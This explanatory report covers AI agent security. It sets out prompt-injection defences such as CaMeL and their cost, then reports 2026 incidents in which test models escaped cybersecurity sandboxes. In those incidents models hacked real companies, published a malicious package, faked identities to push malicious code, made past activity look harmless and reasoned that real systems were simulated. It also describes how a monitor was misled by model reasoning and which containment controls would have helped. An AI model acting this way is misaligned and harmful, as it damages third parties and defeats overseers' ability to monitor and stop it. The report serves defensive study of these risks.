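A filter can also score better than CaMeL on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a model to remove suspicious instructions from everything the agent's tools returned. No attacks succeeded, and the agent solved 74.1% of tasks, compared with 53.6% for CaMeL. But they regard the result partly as evidence that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak. On another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks succeeded against the same filter.

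*INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. A control modelled on CaMeL didn't measurably reduce successful attacks, probably because a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so knowing that an agent is using it gives little basis for deciding what to block. This result applies to the adaptation tested, not to CaMeL in general. A model trained to resist injections did better than the same model without that training.

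Whether the lost tasks are worth it depends on how often attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. Suppose CaMeL stops every attack but costs the user a share u of tasks, each worth v. If a share a of tasks includes an attack, and a share s of attacks would succeed without CaMeL, the design pays for itself when the average loss L from a successful attack is large enough:

L > uv / (as).

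The published AgentDojo results give a u of about 0.29. Suppose one task in 1,000 includes an attack. At a success rate of 0.1%, which Anthropic reported for single attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, CaMeL would be worth using only if a successful attack cost at least about 290,000 times as much as a task is worth, or $290,000 for tasks worth a dollar each. At a success rate of 10%, the threshold would be 2,900 times, or $2,900. CaMeL would rarely make sense for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but it might for one that can pay a company's bills. A successor that loses fewer tasks would have a lower threshold.

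The success rate s is the hardest of these numbers to know because it depends on the attacker. Fable 5.1's 0.1% came from a fixed set of attacks, and automated attackers that could practise and retry succeeded far more often. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failure in security, since attackers will look for the other 1%.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested what happens once the model has been fooled, by making parts of the agent carry out the planted instructions directly. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. For Claude Opus 4.7, the policies reduced the share of tasks completed from 71% to 48%. The test shows how much protection remains if the model is deceived, but not how often an attacker would deceive it in practice.

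Companies have begun to combine the two approaches. Zhou and colleagues cite Google Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, which restrict the websites an agent can read or modify. Claude Code combines fixed permission rules and an optional sandbox with a model that assesses the agent's actions. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses this model, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who leave the sandbox off depend more heavily on the model's assessments.

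## Test models that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI companies found that models in cybersecurity tests had broken into real organisations' systems, mostly from sandboxes that should have had no internet connection. Nobody had jailbroken the models or planted instructions for them. In the largest group of cases, the testers had trusted one boundary without checking it. Some of the models then explained away signs that their surroundings were real.

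### Four incidents with Claude

Companies measure a new model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They switch off the classifiers that normally block such work so that they can measure the model itself. This is safe only if the exercise is isolated from outside systems.

The contractor Irregular built some of these exercises for Anthropic. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected without either company knowing.

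Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had escaped from a test and caused the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

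In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it interpreted the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | As part of the exercise |
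| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs, and took data | As real, but a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | As a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's system | As a copy of the internet, until it recognised its mistake and stopped |

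The repository removed the package from Mythos 5 within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The harm could have been much greater if ordinary users had installed it first.

### Evidence the model explained away

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. It revised this view in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

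Mythos 5 is the clearest case. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the model had reached the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

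Edited replays can't fully reproduce the original test, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Telling a model that it has no internet access, as the testers had, also gives it a reason to treat any real system it reaches as fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the test is misconfigured and the model does have access.

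In three of the four incidents, the model also had trouble reaching its intended target, which gave it a reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution before running it.

### One contractor and four developers

Irregular also tested models for other companies. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. OpenAI disclosed a similar case at about the same time, separate from the Hugging Face incident.

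Google followed on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three organisations' systems in May and, according to Google, stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Irregular said that the same issue had affected the other developers, whom it notified in late July, and that it had since fixed all known problems.

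Google had known about the hacks since July but confirmed them publicly only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. According to Willison, the company thought disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion itself. That was a reasonable point about the damage, but three good outcomes are weak evidence of how the model would behave next time. Gemini may be more consistent than Anthropic's research model, which stopped again in only about 5% of replays when Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had stopped.

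The four developers had separate models and safety teams, yet one contractor's mistake affected them all. A common cause like this can defeat several layers of protection at once. A letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

In a related incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with this access. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code.

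AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the activity began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic took about seven months to find its oldest incident.

### Zero trust applied to agents

Zero trust is an approach to network security that puts the assumption of breach into daily practice. The US standards agency NIST set it out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). The organisation doesn't trust a user or device just because it is inside the network. It checks each request for access and grants only what the task needs for that session. The table adds some related security practices, with an estimate of the effect each would have had in the four Claude incidents.

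| Practice | What it means for a test agent | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No trust from network position | A gateway checks every connection against a list of agreed targets | Prevented all four |
| Outgoing connections denied by default | Only routes that someone has deliberately opened work | Prevented all four |
| Least privilege | The agent gets no access or credentials beyond the exercise | Prevented all four, if it covered network access |
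| Short-lived credentials | Passwords and keys expire quickly | Left them largely unchanged |
| Logs the agent can't alter | A separate system records what the agent does | Left them unchanged until someone read the logs |
| Stop control | A person or monitor can end the run at any moment | Shortened all four, if a monitor raised the alarm |
| Rehearsed recovery | Staff practise containing an intrusion and warning victims | Left the intrusions unchanged but shortened the aftermath |

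Opus 4.7 inferred that the real company was a permitted target partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network, which is the mistake the first practice is meant to prevent. A gateway that allowed connections only to listed targets would have blocked the connection, whatever the model had inferred.

Anthropic already thought the exercises were sealed, so another written rule would have changed nothing. Someone has to try to connect to the outside from within an exercise and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The partners should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

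Denying connections by default would not have stopped OpenAI's models from reaching Hugging Face, because they exploited a previously unknown flaw in a gateway they were allowed to use for downloading software. AISI could have applied least privilege by opening only the download sites that the agents needed, which would probably have prevented most of their contact with strangers. Such limits also work on agents that can run any command. Policies like CaMeL's, which govern the data inside an agent, are harder to apply to such agents.

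Short-lived credentials would have done little to stop the agents, because they worked so fast. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881, using credentials it found in the exercise. Credentials that worked only inside the exercise would have stopped it at that point, but credentials that expired after a few hours would not. Shorter lifetimes help more against an attacker who waits before using stolen credentials.

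### Records and stop controls

Anthropic had records of these intrusions for months before it looked for them. It had been reviewing only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards, so it could not interrupt the incidents, though the logs helped it reconstruct them. Claude did not try to hide anything in the four cases, so tamper-proof storage would have made no difference. Such storage would have mattered more in AISI's test, because the agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

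A monitor can also draw the wrong conclusion from a complete record. When Anthropic tested the monitor it uses to review internal activity after the fact, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the rate rose to about 50%.

Removing the reasoning from every review would create a different gap, because the monitor would have caught the research model only after that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Reviewing each run both with and without the reasoning should catch more than either review alone.

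Mythos 5 published its package about 1,370 actions after it first reached the internet, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to act. Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access during a test. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

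Ending the task gives more protection than blocking single actions. Auto mode in Claude Code would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. It lets the agent continue after a denial and asks the user only after three in a row. If denials were independent, the chance that any three consecutive actions would trigger that question would be

0.66³ ≈ 29% for Mythos 5, and 0.07³ ≈ 0.03% for the research model.

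Real denials probably come in clusters, which would raise both figures. But the research model's attack resembled an ordinary exercise, so it could have continued for a long time before anyone heard about it.

The stop control also has to work outside the model. In replays, a reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Software that cuts the connection doesn't become less effective over later turns. The agent needs its own way to quit too. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it couldn't reach its target, and seven more times after that, but the exercise gave it no way to quit.

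Recovery after the agent has stopped includes notifying the affected organisations. Anthropic took three days to do this after it identified the first three incidents, and after another three days it still hadn't reached one of them. Such a delay matters when an agent has taken working credentials, and a rehearsed plan with contacts and assigned duties could have shortened it.

### Models as insiders

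In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed applying such controls to every advanced model a company uses. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat models as they treat employees with access to important systems. Companies establish these employees' identities, limit their privileges and log what they do, because an honest employee can still make a mistake and an attacker can take over an employee's account.

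Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He argues that the company using a model should decide what it can reach and do, and enforce those limits outside the model. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. No model should check its own work, and each important action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter. Microsoft sells both AI models and security products, so it has a commercial interest in this separation, but the test incidents support much of his argument.

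The incidents especially support Nadella's warning about using one opaque model to watch another, which he says can produce "nested black boxes". The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulation failed in this way. Nadella also insists that companies be able to read a model's reasoning, though he accepts that the reasoning may not be faithful. Anthropic needed to read its models' reasoning to investigate the incidents, and in July it drew too strong a conclusion from that reasoning.

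The comparison with employees is less helpful for vetting. An employer can learn something from a person's references and record, as AI companies do when they vet human users. Anthropic's equivalent for a model is testing before release, and those tests did not reveal that misbehaviour this severe was likely. A company may also run thousands of copies of a model that all share the same weakness, while an employee's mistake is limited to one person.

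Training can reduce the risk. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, designed to provoke misbehaviour, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, each time after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they are high enough that testers still need a sealed sandbox.

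### The price of containment

Usability had already influenced how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The company trained one version with some exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and one without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

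External controls can slow other work. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It had begun a wider security effort in April, before anyone had found the incidents. As part of that effort, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams had stopped developing most new features. The company also cut standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it overlooked tests run by contractors.

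Automatic stops also interrupt legitimate work. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and each flag ends the run. If the errors are independent, a run as long as Mythos 5's would end by mistake with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁸¹ ≈ 85%.

To mistakenly stop fewer than 5% of such runs, the monitor could flag at most about one in 37,000 harmless actions. A tester could instead have a person approve each doubtful action, but the run, which may last more than 30 hours, would have to wait for each approval.

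Tighter isolation can also make a test less informative. AISI had given its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model tested without it may appear less dangerous than it is. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls, which someone must configure for each exercise. Gateways, monitors and log stores also need regular maintenance and security updates, and a model can use a flaw in one of them to get out of the test environment, as OpenAI found with its download gateway.
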